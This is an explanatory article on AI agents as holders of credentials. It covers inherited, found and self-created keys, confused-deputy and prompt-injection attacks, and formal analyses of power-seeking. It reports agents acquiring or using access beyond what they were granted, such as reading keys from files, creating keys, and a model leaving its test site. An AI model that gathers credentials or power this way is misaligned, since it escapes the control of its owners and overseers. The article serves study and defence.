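# AI Agents as Keyholders: Credentials, Resources and Power-Seeking

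## What does an AI agent hold when it holds a credential?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or other companies' programs. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, edit a file or start a server. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the model.

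A credential is proof that the sender of a request is allowed to make it. Almost everything an agent might read or change belongs to somebody, and the computers that control access to it respond only to requests that come with a credential. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but programs mostly use others, such as API keys, tokens and signing keys. Until recently, few AI systems needed any. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit body for login standards, described the change in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written for the US government's standards institute. A year earlier, most uses of AI ran through chat windows with no tools attached. By March 2026, agents routinely entered company systems, ran code, sent emails and made payments.

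An agent with credentials can use money, machines and information that it does not own. Computer security and AI safety overlap on the questions of whether such access amounts to power and whether an agent with a routine task might have reason to acquire more access.

### One agent's working day

Suppose a small software company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its invoicing program and get the repaired version to customers.

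An agent needs a model before it can do anything. The model runs on the servers of a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and as the OpenID Foundation noted, direct access to those servers still required an API key in March 2026. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs use, and an API key is a long random string that belongs to a customer's account. The program that runs the agent sends the key with every request, and the provider charges the account. The key stays the same and often works until somebody cancels it.

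The first real job is to read the repository, the shared store where the company keeps its code. Here the credential is an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard for granting access to an account without sharing the password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the steps. The program asks the account's owner for access, and the owner approves. The program exchanges this approval for an access token at an authorization server, then presents the token whenever it requests files from the server that holds them. The token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers, and usually a lifetime. The sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a "refresh" token that the program can use to get a replacement.

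The invoices need current exchange rates, which the company buys from a data service. This requires a second API key, and each request costs the company a little money. Next the agent has to check a settings page that has no API, so it opens the page in the developer's own browser, where the developer is already logged in. When the developer logged in that morning, the site checked the password and gave the browser a session cookie, a small file that the browser sends with every later request so that nobody has to type the password again. The agent can therefore use the developer's account without ever seeing the password.

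The last step is deployment, which means putting the repaired program on the machines that serve customers. The agent does this with a service account, an account at the cloud provider that belongs to a program instead of a person. Customers' computers will install the update only if it carries the company's digital signature, so the agent also uses a signing key. This is a secret number from which a computer produces a signature that anyone can check against a matching public number. The signing key makes other people's machines accept a file as the company's own work, so misusing it can do more harm than misusing an account, even though the key doesn't give access to one.

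By evening the agent has used six credentials without typing a password. A careful company would have let a separate build system hold the last two.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that when an agent acts for a person, the service has to authenticate the software and also confirm that a particular person delegated the task. The OAuth standard uses different error codes for authentication and authorization failures. A server should answer an expired or revoked token with error 401, and a valid token that does not cover the action with error 403. The 403 response may also name the scope required.

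Most of the credentials in the example are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them, like a cloakroom ticket. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same ways as any other, without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. Typical API keys and ordinary session cookies are bearer credentials too, which is why thieves collect them. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that copies cookies out of a victim's browser. Because cookies often stay valid for a long time, the thief can get into the account without learning the password.

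Their remedy, now built into Google's Chrome browser, ties the session to one machine. A security chip in the computer generates a pair of keys and never releases the private one. The website issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove that it still has the private key to get the next one, so a stolen cookie soon stops working. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for business customers who use Chrome on Windows. It is a good defence against a thief on another machine, but much less so against an agent working in the browser on the developer's own laptop, because that agent is already on the right machine.

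### Four ways to come by a credential

Somebody can issue an agent a credential of its own. Failing that, the agent can inherit its user's, find one, or create one.

The cleanest arrangement is to issue the agent a credential under its own identity, with a narrow scope and a short lifetime. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, but its members have seen working systems that keep tokens with four-month lifetimes in a vault for agents to use.

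Inheritance is common enough that the foundation ranks it as the most pressing security threat in the field, ahead of any new attack. Users hand their agents passwords, API keys, OAuth tokens and session cookies. An agent that runs on a person's computer often gets that person's files, browser sessions and company logins without anyone deciding to grant them. The cause is older than AI agents. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro complained that every widely used operating system routinely ran programs with far more access than they needed. Their example is the card game Solitaire, which has to draw a window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a game. It runs with all of its user's permissions, so it could search the user's email and sell the contents without breaking any of the system's rules.

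A program that can read its user's files can also find the keys that people leave in them. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated that a malicious add-on could extract configuration files and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to remote machines) through Claude Desktop and Cursor, two programs in which people run agents. The OpenID Foundation cites this case. The demonstration involved theft by an outsider, but it worked only because the agent could already reach the keys.

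An agent can take the fourth route without already having a key for the service. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, relied on dynamic client registration, which let any program register with a server and receive credentials immediately. South calls this a critical flaw because it fills a server with clients that nobody can trace to a developer or an organisation. An agent with the right to administer a cloud account can also create keys, for itself or for other programs.

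How an agent got a credential matters most when someone wants to revoke it, which means making it stop working before it expires. Revoking a token is simple if the company issued it to one agent. Revoking a credential the agent inherited from a user locks out the user too. A company is also unlikely to revoke a key it doesn't know the agent has, which may well be the case if the agent found the key or created it.

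### Whose name goes in the log

A server records each request under the account that the credential belongs to, because it usually has no other evidence of who sent it. If the agent presents the developer's cookie, the log shows the developer. The OpenID Foundation reports private equity firms whose AI assistants read email and documents under a partner's login while they research a merger, and insurers whose agents decide claims under a human adjuster's name. When something goes wrong, an investigator cannot tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Tools that limit the rate of requests or flag odd behaviour also work less well, because they are designed for one actor with steady habits per credential, and an agent may make thousands of requests an hour under a person's name.

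The technical answer is to replace impersonation with delegation. South describes tokens with separate fields for the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out, so that every log entry can show both. This works when the agent uses a service's API, but not when it moves the mouse and fills in forms, because the session then looks like any other visitor's. Adoption is also at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reported survey results from November showing that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs and four in ten have yet to work out how those agents log in. NIST, the US standards institute, is still collecting comments on a project that it opened in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

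### Permission and authority

Even a complete list of an agent's credentials would understate what the agent can do. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority explains why. Permission covers the actions a program may perform on things it can reach directly. Authority covers every effect it can cause, whether directly or through other programs it may legitimately interact with. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although he never gains the permission.

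Suppose the company in the invoicing example sensibly moves the service account and the signing key from the agent to an automatic build system. Whenever the code in the program's repository changes, the system builds the program, signs it and ships it. The agent keeps one credential, a token that lets it edit text files in that repository alone. In effect, the token lets the agent decide what runs on the company's production machines and on the computer of every customer who installs the update, even though on paper it grants a very small permission.

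Adding a human reviewer who reads each change before the build system picks it up leaves the token and its scope unchanged but considerably reduces the agent's authority. How much depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. Authority is hard to audit because it depends on the behaviour of everyone and everything along the path, and Miller and Shapiro concede that nobody can in general predict whether a program will eventually gain a particular access. An analysis of the permissions alone can reliably rule some access out, but otherwise it can only return "maybe", and that will often be the answer for an agent with a shell, a browser and a colleague who approves things quickly.

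### Capabilities and the confused deputy

One school of computer security traces the problem to how systems grant access. Its central idea, the capability, dates to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, according to Miller and Shapiro. A capability is a reference that indivisibly combines the identity of an object, permission to use it, and the means of using it. (The word does not refer here to what an AI model can do.) Two ordinary Unix commands show the difference. A user who copies a file with "cp" gives the program two file names. The program needs access to every file the user can open, because the user might name any of them. With "cat", the user can get the same result by having the shell open the two files and pass them to the program, which then needs access only to those two.

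*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the best-known argument for capabilities through a story it calls "nearly true." Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates a customer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had come across the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for some optional debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

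The customer had no permission to touch the billing records, but had the authority to destroy them through the compiler. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler getting some of its access from the customer and some from the operators, while being unable to specify which it was using for a given request. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler actual access to the output file, and could not have done so for the billing records without having access to them.

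AI agents are prone to becoming confused deputies, programs tricked into misusing their own authority. For example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page during another task carries them out with its own credentials. Most research on agent security deals with situations of this kind. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed 128 papers, sort threats by how much access the attacker has, so every threat in their scheme begins with an attacker. In power-seeking, the agent's pursuit of a goal drives how it uses its access, and nobody has tricked it. The OpenID Foundation also notes that an agent may pursue aims at odds with its user's intent without outside manipulation. The two cases can look identical to the server that receives the request.

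### Agents as keyholders

The term "keyholder" describes an agent by what its credentials let it access, rather than by what its model can do unaided. If one company gives a model a token for reading public documentation and another gives the same model the cloud administrator's service account, the model has the same skills at both companies but can access far more at the second.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The report examines how people might lose control of AI systems. It focuses on three factors outside the system rather than on the system's abilities and tendencies, because researchers do not yet agree which of those would lead to a loss of control, or at what level. Deployment context is what the system is used for and the setting it is used in. A system that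 transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army choose targets share a setting but carry very different risks. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as a working email connection. Permissions are what authorize the system to use them. A system can have either without the other, as when it is connected to a social media site but has no permission to post there.

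Credentials fall into more than one category of this scheme. A service account key supplies both the means of acting and the authorization, and Stix and colleagues list credential management among the affordances, warning that a system which has it could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. "Permission" also has more than one meaning here. For Apollo, it means what the developers have enabled a system to do. A server applies only its own rules, so an agent that presents an administrator's key it found in a file gets in, whatever its developers intended. The keyholder view counts that key among the credentials the agent holds. Apollo's scheme can include it too, since Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, allows that a system may gain access through its own actions as well as through people's choices. But someone who reviewed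 only the permissions the company meant to grant would miss that key.

The keyholder view leaves out skill. According to Stix and colleagues, a system's abilities limit what it can do, and its affordances help determine how close it gets to that limit. A cloud administrator's key, for example, is of little use to a model that cannot operate cloud systems.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps the agent reach another goal. For example, the coding agent might seek a login to the production server only to find out why the repair failed there.

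Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Theorists have tried to measure this ability in more than one way. Power-seeking does not require a drive for power, so an agent that collects logins only to finish a repair could still meet the definition if those logins give it enough access.

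## In what sense is access a form of power?

Whether a set of logins gives an agent power depends on what "power" means. Philosophers use the word in several senses, and two ways of measuring power give quite different results for the same logins.

### Power to act and power over people

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to from power-over. The broader the range of actions somebody can carry out, the more power-to they have. They have power over another person to the extent that they can get that person to do things the person otherwise wouldn't. Power-over can be harmless. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for its good, has power over the players without disempowering them. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination".

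A credential works on computers, so it directly gives an agent power-to. It can also give the agent power over people who depend on those computers. An agent with an administrator's account could lock an employee out of the payroll system, or email staff from a manager's address with instructions they would follow. Bales defines domination so that having this ability is enough, even if no one uses it, though he accepts that some would deny that unused power disempowers anyone.

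Power-to, unlike domination, need not have a victim. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients also benefit. Bales uses this point against a quick argument that humans must lose power if AI systems acquire it. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, so a further step is needed to show that humans would lose power. One possible step is that acquiring resources can leave less for others. A new mining technology may leave more metal for everyone, but a thief deprives the victim, and even honest buyers can exhaust a limited stock.

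The invoicing agent has credentials of both kinds. The developers can still read the repository when the agent reads it, but when the agent buys exchange-rate data or starts a server, it spends money that the company can't spend again.

### Control, robustness and usefulness

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) argues that people who worry about power-seeking AI use the word "power" for three different ideas. Two of them are control of resources and robustness. Control of resources is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The President of the United States has a lot of it. Robustness is being well placed to reach a particular goal even if things go wrong. In the paper's example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. That person is better placed to get there, even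 if the bus arrives on time and the money is never needed.

The last is usefulness for many goals, or "goal agnostic" power. An agent has this power if an observer who doesn't know its goals would still expect it to succeed.

A spare login to the production server adds robustness but no new resources. The company's cloud account does give some control of resources, but very little in Levinstein and Rushing's sense, because they count only resources that could affect humanity's fate. All the iron on Earth would count but a moon of Jupiter wouldn't, and most companies' servers are more like the moon than the iron.

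Levinstein and Rushing think that an AI with goals will predictably seek robustness, but that the danger to humanity comes mainly from control of resources. They are agnostic about whether seeking robustness leads to controlling resources. On their account, an agent keeping a second login in case the first one fails is only weak evidence that it would take over a data centre. They also stress that robustness depends on the agent's goal and skills, just as a car is a more reliable way to get to work only for someone who can drive.

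### A formula for usefulness

Usefulness for many goals is the easiest of the three to turn into mathematics, because one can average over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity that they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The letter s stands for the agent's current state, a full description of its situation, including any keys it holds. R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and represents one goal the agent might have. V\*(s) is the most reward that an agent with that goal could collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ (gamma) to the power k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. E means the average over many reward functions, drawn from a distribution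 the theorist chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being where it starts, regardless of its control over the future. The fraction in front converts the result to a per-step scale. A reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which the fraction turns back into 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect before learning its goal. Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about when seeking POWER is optimal, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

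### Counting outcomes in bits

The other measure leaves goals out. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a universal alternative to utility functions designed case by case. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness:

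empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. Engineers call the maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a channel can reliably carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors.

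Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures the influence an agent could have, even if the agent never uses it. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

An agent's empowerment includes only the effects its sensors can detect. A key that lets an agent delete a company's files from a server without ever showing it the result therefore adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, even though the company loses its files if the agent uses the key.

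### One key, two answers

Suppose an agent's work has twelve possible end states. The agent can reach three of them with the access it already has, and a key would open the other nine. It reaches any open end state in one step and then stays there. Each end state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

A perfect player goes to the best end state it can reach. With n end states to choose from, POWER here is therefore the average value of the highest of n random draws. All n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the highest averages n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues give the first two values, 1/2 for one draw and 2/3 for two. The average is 3/4 for three draws and 12/13 for twelve. γ cancels out. Empowerment is log₂ n. In the last row of the table, which describes a larger world, a second key again multiplies the number of end states by four.

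| End states within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no key) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 12 (with the key) | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | 3.58 bits |
| 48 (with a second key) | 48/49 ≈ 0.98 | 5.58 bits |

The first key raises POWER by less than a quarter but more than doubles empowerment. POWER depends only on the best option. With three end states, the agent can already do fairly well on a typical goal, and the nine that the key adds help only when one of them beats all three. That happens three times in four, usually by a modest margin. The second key raises POWER even less, since POWER can't go above 1 here. Empowerment depends on the number of options, regardless of their value, so each fourfold increase adds two bits.

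Whether POWER makes a key look less important depends heavily on the distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the agent will instead want exactly one of the twelve end states, picked at random, and the others are worth nothing to it, POWER is 1/4 without the key and 1 with it. A key matters much more to an agent that needs a specific outcome than to one that would be content with several, and most of the routine tasks that companies give their agents require a specific outcome.

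### Estimating the effect of a login

Nobody has a list of all the states an agent can reach with a real login, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work from records of what agents did. Standard empowerment covers every way an agent might act, whereas their "effective empowerment" covers only the actions it does take. It measures how much an action reveals about the agent's state a random number of steps later, with short delays more likely than long ones.

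Their program, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each page and each action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions of the same situation. Neural networks then learn to pick the page that came later in the same run from a batch that includes pages from other runs. They do this first with the current page alone, then with the current page and the action. If knowing the action makes the right page easier to pick, the action had some influence, and the average difference between the two scores is the estimate of that influence. Song and colleagues checked the method on two puzzles small enough to calculate the true value, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

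The login test took place in WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically. Song and colleagues turned this off for the administration panel of an online shop, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. They describe that page as hidden, but their instructions to the agents included its address, so the test is more about using a credential that someone has pointed out than about hunting for one.

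GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed on all 20 attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. Song and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's valid and invalid login entries within each run, then compared the two. The mean was 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

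Most of the evidence comes from passwords, with 0.154 bits for valid ones and −0.112 for invalid ones. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, and the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest that a correct username gives no access until the agent also enters the right password.

True mutual information can't be negative, so the figures below zero come from errors in the approximation, which is a reason to trust the ranking more than the sizes. The 0.268 bits also isn't directly comparable to the two bits in the twelve-state example, because the two bits are the most the agent could do with the key, while the 0.268 reflects what GPT-4o did after typing. And because the figures compare entries that worked with entries that failed, they don't show whether logging in stands out from other successful actions, such as submitting a search.

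Elsewhere in the study, high estimates came from behaviour that had little to do with useful control. On an imitation of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for outside websites, often the real Reddit, in about 40% of runs. The variety of pages inflated its estimate even though it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test where three models failed almost every task, the smaller ones had higher estimates because they made up invalid commands and received a wide range of error messages. The method also doesn't measure influence over what other agents believe and decide, so it would not count an agent's success in persuading a colleague to approve something.

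Song and colleagues present the login test as a case study in power-seeking but acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't mean that an agent is seeking power. Here it clearly doesn't, because the agent had to log in to do its job. The study does show that a successful login can leave a measurable trace in an agent's record even when no one has labelled logins as important, which might be useful for monitoring.

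### Some awkward keys

The POWER formula counts a key even if the agent doesn't know it has it, because a perfect player would use it. For example, the key to the nine extra end states might be in a configuration file that the agent could read at any time but hasn't opened. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

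Their solution is to replace perfect play with the best plan the agent knows about. The agent then has a POWER of 3/4 before it reads the file and 12/13 afterwards, although nobody has granted it any new access. Salge and colleagues make a related adjustment to empowerment, so that an agent that can't tell which situation it is in has, on average, the same empowerment as one that can, or less. The 3/4 figure is better for predicting what the agent will do in the short term. A company deciding where to keep its keys should use 12/13, because coding agents open configuration files all the time.

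Access may also be to something trivial. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a robot decides which controls will work for a person. In one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of the four goals the person might have. In the other arrangement, the person can reach any of the four goals, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

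The same goes for an agent with a key to a page of colour settings. POWER can also overvalue this key if every combination of colours counts as a separate state with its own random reward. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, either by choosing a realistic set of goals or, like Levinstein and Rushing, by counting only certain resources.

Neither formula has a term for rights, which is a problem when the owner can cancel the key at any moment. Both depend on what will happen, so a key that the owner could cancel but never does is worth as much as a permanent one. If there is an even chance that the owner cancels the key before the agent gets to use it, and the agent can see whether it still works, the agent's average POWER is halfway between 3/4 and 12/13, or about 0.84. In the twelve-state example, the agent needs the key only once, so cancelling it afterwards changes nothing,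 just as cancelling a payment key doesn't bring back a payment. But when a key for renting servers by the hour stops working, the agent loses the servers.

A key that can create other keys is the hardest case for these measures. Suppose the agent can go straight to one of its three end states or first use a step, which brings no reward, to create a key that opens all twelve. For a very impatient agent, with γ near 0, POWER stays close to 3/4, as though the ability to create keys were worthless. For a very patient one, it approaches 12/13. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead one looks. It is 2 bits over one step, since the agent can reach four states, and 3.58 bits over two. Turner and colleagues object that this choice of horizon is arbitrary. In practice, anyone who judges a key only by what it opens immediately will underrate one that can create others.

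An agent can also make its access more robust by creating keys. A second key to the same twelve end states adds nothing to either measure if the first never fails. But if the owner cancels each key with probability one half, independently of the other, the second key raises average POWER from 0.84 to 0.88. The gain would disappear if cancelling the first key also cancelled everything the agent had created with it.

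### Access compared with ownership

While a credential works, it can be as useful as ownership. A cloud administrator's key will start the same machines for an agent as for the company that pays for them. Bales borrows a rough definition of power from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counts as power whatever is useful to many kinds of agents with many different goals. This definition doesn't require ownership, so access is a form of power-to. How much power it gives depends on what the agent can reach with it and whether the agent can use what it reaches.

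Access is less secure than ownership. An owner can normally keep other people out and go to court if somebody takes the property. An agent with a borrowed key usually shares the resource with the people who gave it the key, so it lacks the leverage of a sole holder. It also has no claim against anyone if the key stops working. The owner keeps a kind of power over the agent as long as the owner knows about the key and can cancel it.

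To overcome that, an agent would have to use its access to produce something that outlasts the credential. Some of the invoicing agent's credentials would allow this. If the company cancels the signing key, for example, customers' computers may reject the next update, but the previous one stays installed.

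## Why would an agent with an ordinary task want more access?

Some things are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems would therefore tend to seek much the same things, whatever their designers built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls a value "convergent" if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

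Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Sharadin quotes the passage in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom writes that in many situations such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for a while, but only until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them.

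An agent that fixes invoicing software and could use one more login is a long way from this, but the reasoning has the same form. For credentials it needs four premises:

1. The agent plans towards an outcome.
2. More access raises its chance of success for most of the outcomes it might be planning towards.
3. Getting the access costs less than the access is worth.
4. Nothing in the agent's motives rules out getting it.

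If all four conditions hold, the agent will try to get more access. "Want" here means only that its planning favours plans in which it has that access.

The conclusion leaves open how the agent would get more access. Sharadin points out that philosophers have long used arguments of this form to reach friendlier conclusions. On one reading of Kant, for example, anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so has reason to want a world in which people help each other. A coding agent without a production login could likewise ask a developer for one. Whether it asks or searches the developer's files depends mostly on the drawbacks of each method and what the agent is willing to do.

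### Does the agent plan towards an outcome?

Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists conditions an AI system must meet before it would seek power as a means to something else. The agency conditions are that it can search over plans and choose between them, that this search drives its behaviour, and that it acts coherently enough to carry out the plan it picks. A program that reacts only to the latest message doesn't plan ahead, so it would not seek a credential that would help it three steps later. The system must also consider plans that involve gaining power in ways nobody intended, which requires enough knowledge of the world to see that such plans exist.

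The motivation conditions are that the system cares at least a little about causing outcomes in the world, and does so over a period long enough to get power and then use it. Carlsmith's example is an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but the agent may not have time.

An agent's short time horizon protects well against large, slow attempts to gain power, but much less against small, quick ones, such as taking credentials. Reading a key out of a configuration file takes about a second, and the key may work immediately, so an agent that cares about nothing beyond the next ten minutes can still benefit from it.

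Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions. He also thinks companies are deliberately building systems that meet more of them, since a system that can complete a week-long coding project has to make plans and carry them out. Thorstad (2024) is more cautious in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, noting that it may not be obvious that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimising them. But seeking a small amount of access requires much less than optimisation. The agent only has to notice that a missing login is holding up the next step, and the user has usually typed in the outcome it should work towards.

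### Does access help with most outcomes?

Mathematicians have tried to prove this premise, and their basic method is counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three endings is worth 10 to the player, another 5 and the third 0. There are six ways to assign these values. Death is the best ending in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favour turning right.

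To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. Their central theorem is that if one set of final situations an agent could reach contains a copy of a smaller set, at least as many shuffles favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller. Since being switched off is a single final situation, they conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid it in many environments.

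In the earlier example, the agent could reach three of the twelve end states without a key and needed the key for the other nine. Those nine contain three separate copies of the first three, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that this makes the tendency to seek the key at least three times as strong. This fits the earlier result that the best of the twelve end states is behind the key three times in four (9/12). The same reasoning applies to keeping a key rather than giving it up.

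The theorem has demanding assumptions. There are finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and it always acts optimally. In the version that applies most widely, the agent also cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so nothing that happens while it fetches the key matters. Turner and colleagues have a related result for less patient agents, but it needs symmetries that few environments have. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour, as logging in as administrator would be for an agent that can open a log file directly. In their example, one route leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 (their measure of how well an agent could do on average over many goals) and another to a position with only 2/3. The stronger position gives access to everything the weaker one does and more, yet the route to the weaker one is optimal for two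 thirds of randomly drawn goals.

Real agents don't act optimally, and Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument doesn't require them to. They replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure has some adjustable setting, such as a reward function or just a number. Suppose that each setting that makes the procedure choose the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged in n ways that make it choose the larger set, without counting any resulting setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only on a 1 meets this condition despite having little intelligence, while one that always sends him to the ghost fails it because changing the number makes no difference.

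Better training methods seem to be more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player who leaves the first room can see far more screens than one who stays. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore explores much better and can probably be sent to many parts of the level. An agent that runs on written instructions also looks highly retargetable, since its user can send it towards a different outcome by typing a different sentence. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results don't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable, and aren't a cause for concern if the agent is aligned with human interests.

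Thorstad objects to the counting itself, because an agent has only one set of goals and the shuffled versions of those goals don't affect what it does. Those versions matter only if the designers might easily have chosen one of them instead, and showing that requires an argument about designers. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guess at what developers will choose, but they think it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids bad incentives.

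Thorstad also proposes a test case called Dreamland, which replaces the single "switched off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If counting states predicts what agents choose, most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland. If they would, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide. The colour settings mentioned earlier raise the same problem. If the nine end states behind the key are colour schemes that the agent values equally, they amount to one draw rather than nine, and the chance that the best outcome is behind the key drops from 75% to 25%.

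In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an imaginary agent called Sia would do if her desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later, but finds no such tendency towards acquiring resources or improving herself. A credential would seem to give an agent more choices later. However, in a reply to comments on a draft, Gallow explained that steps which give Sia more choices later also leave more to chance, so the two tendencies partly offset each other, and Gallow had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. In a separate comment, Gallow invited critics to say what probabilities they would assign to Sia's desires instead. For an agent with an ordinary task, we have better information than a random draw because somebody wrote the task down.

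Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the premise. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If a new position offers everything the old one did and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. In the twelve-state example, a free key is better 75% of the time and makes no difference otherwise, so an agent that breaks ties by coin toss would take it 87.5% of the time. If the new position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get it.

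Few real choices are this clear-cut, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases there may be no ranking of an agent's options by power that predicts its choice. Suppose there are twelve possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two logins. The backup login lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other eleven equally likely. The deployment login lets it give any one outcome a probability of 3/14, with 1/14 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will take the backup login, which is certain to prevent that outcome, while the deployment login would leave a 1/14 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the deployment login, which gives it a 3/14 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/11. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals therefore can't predict which login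 it would take.

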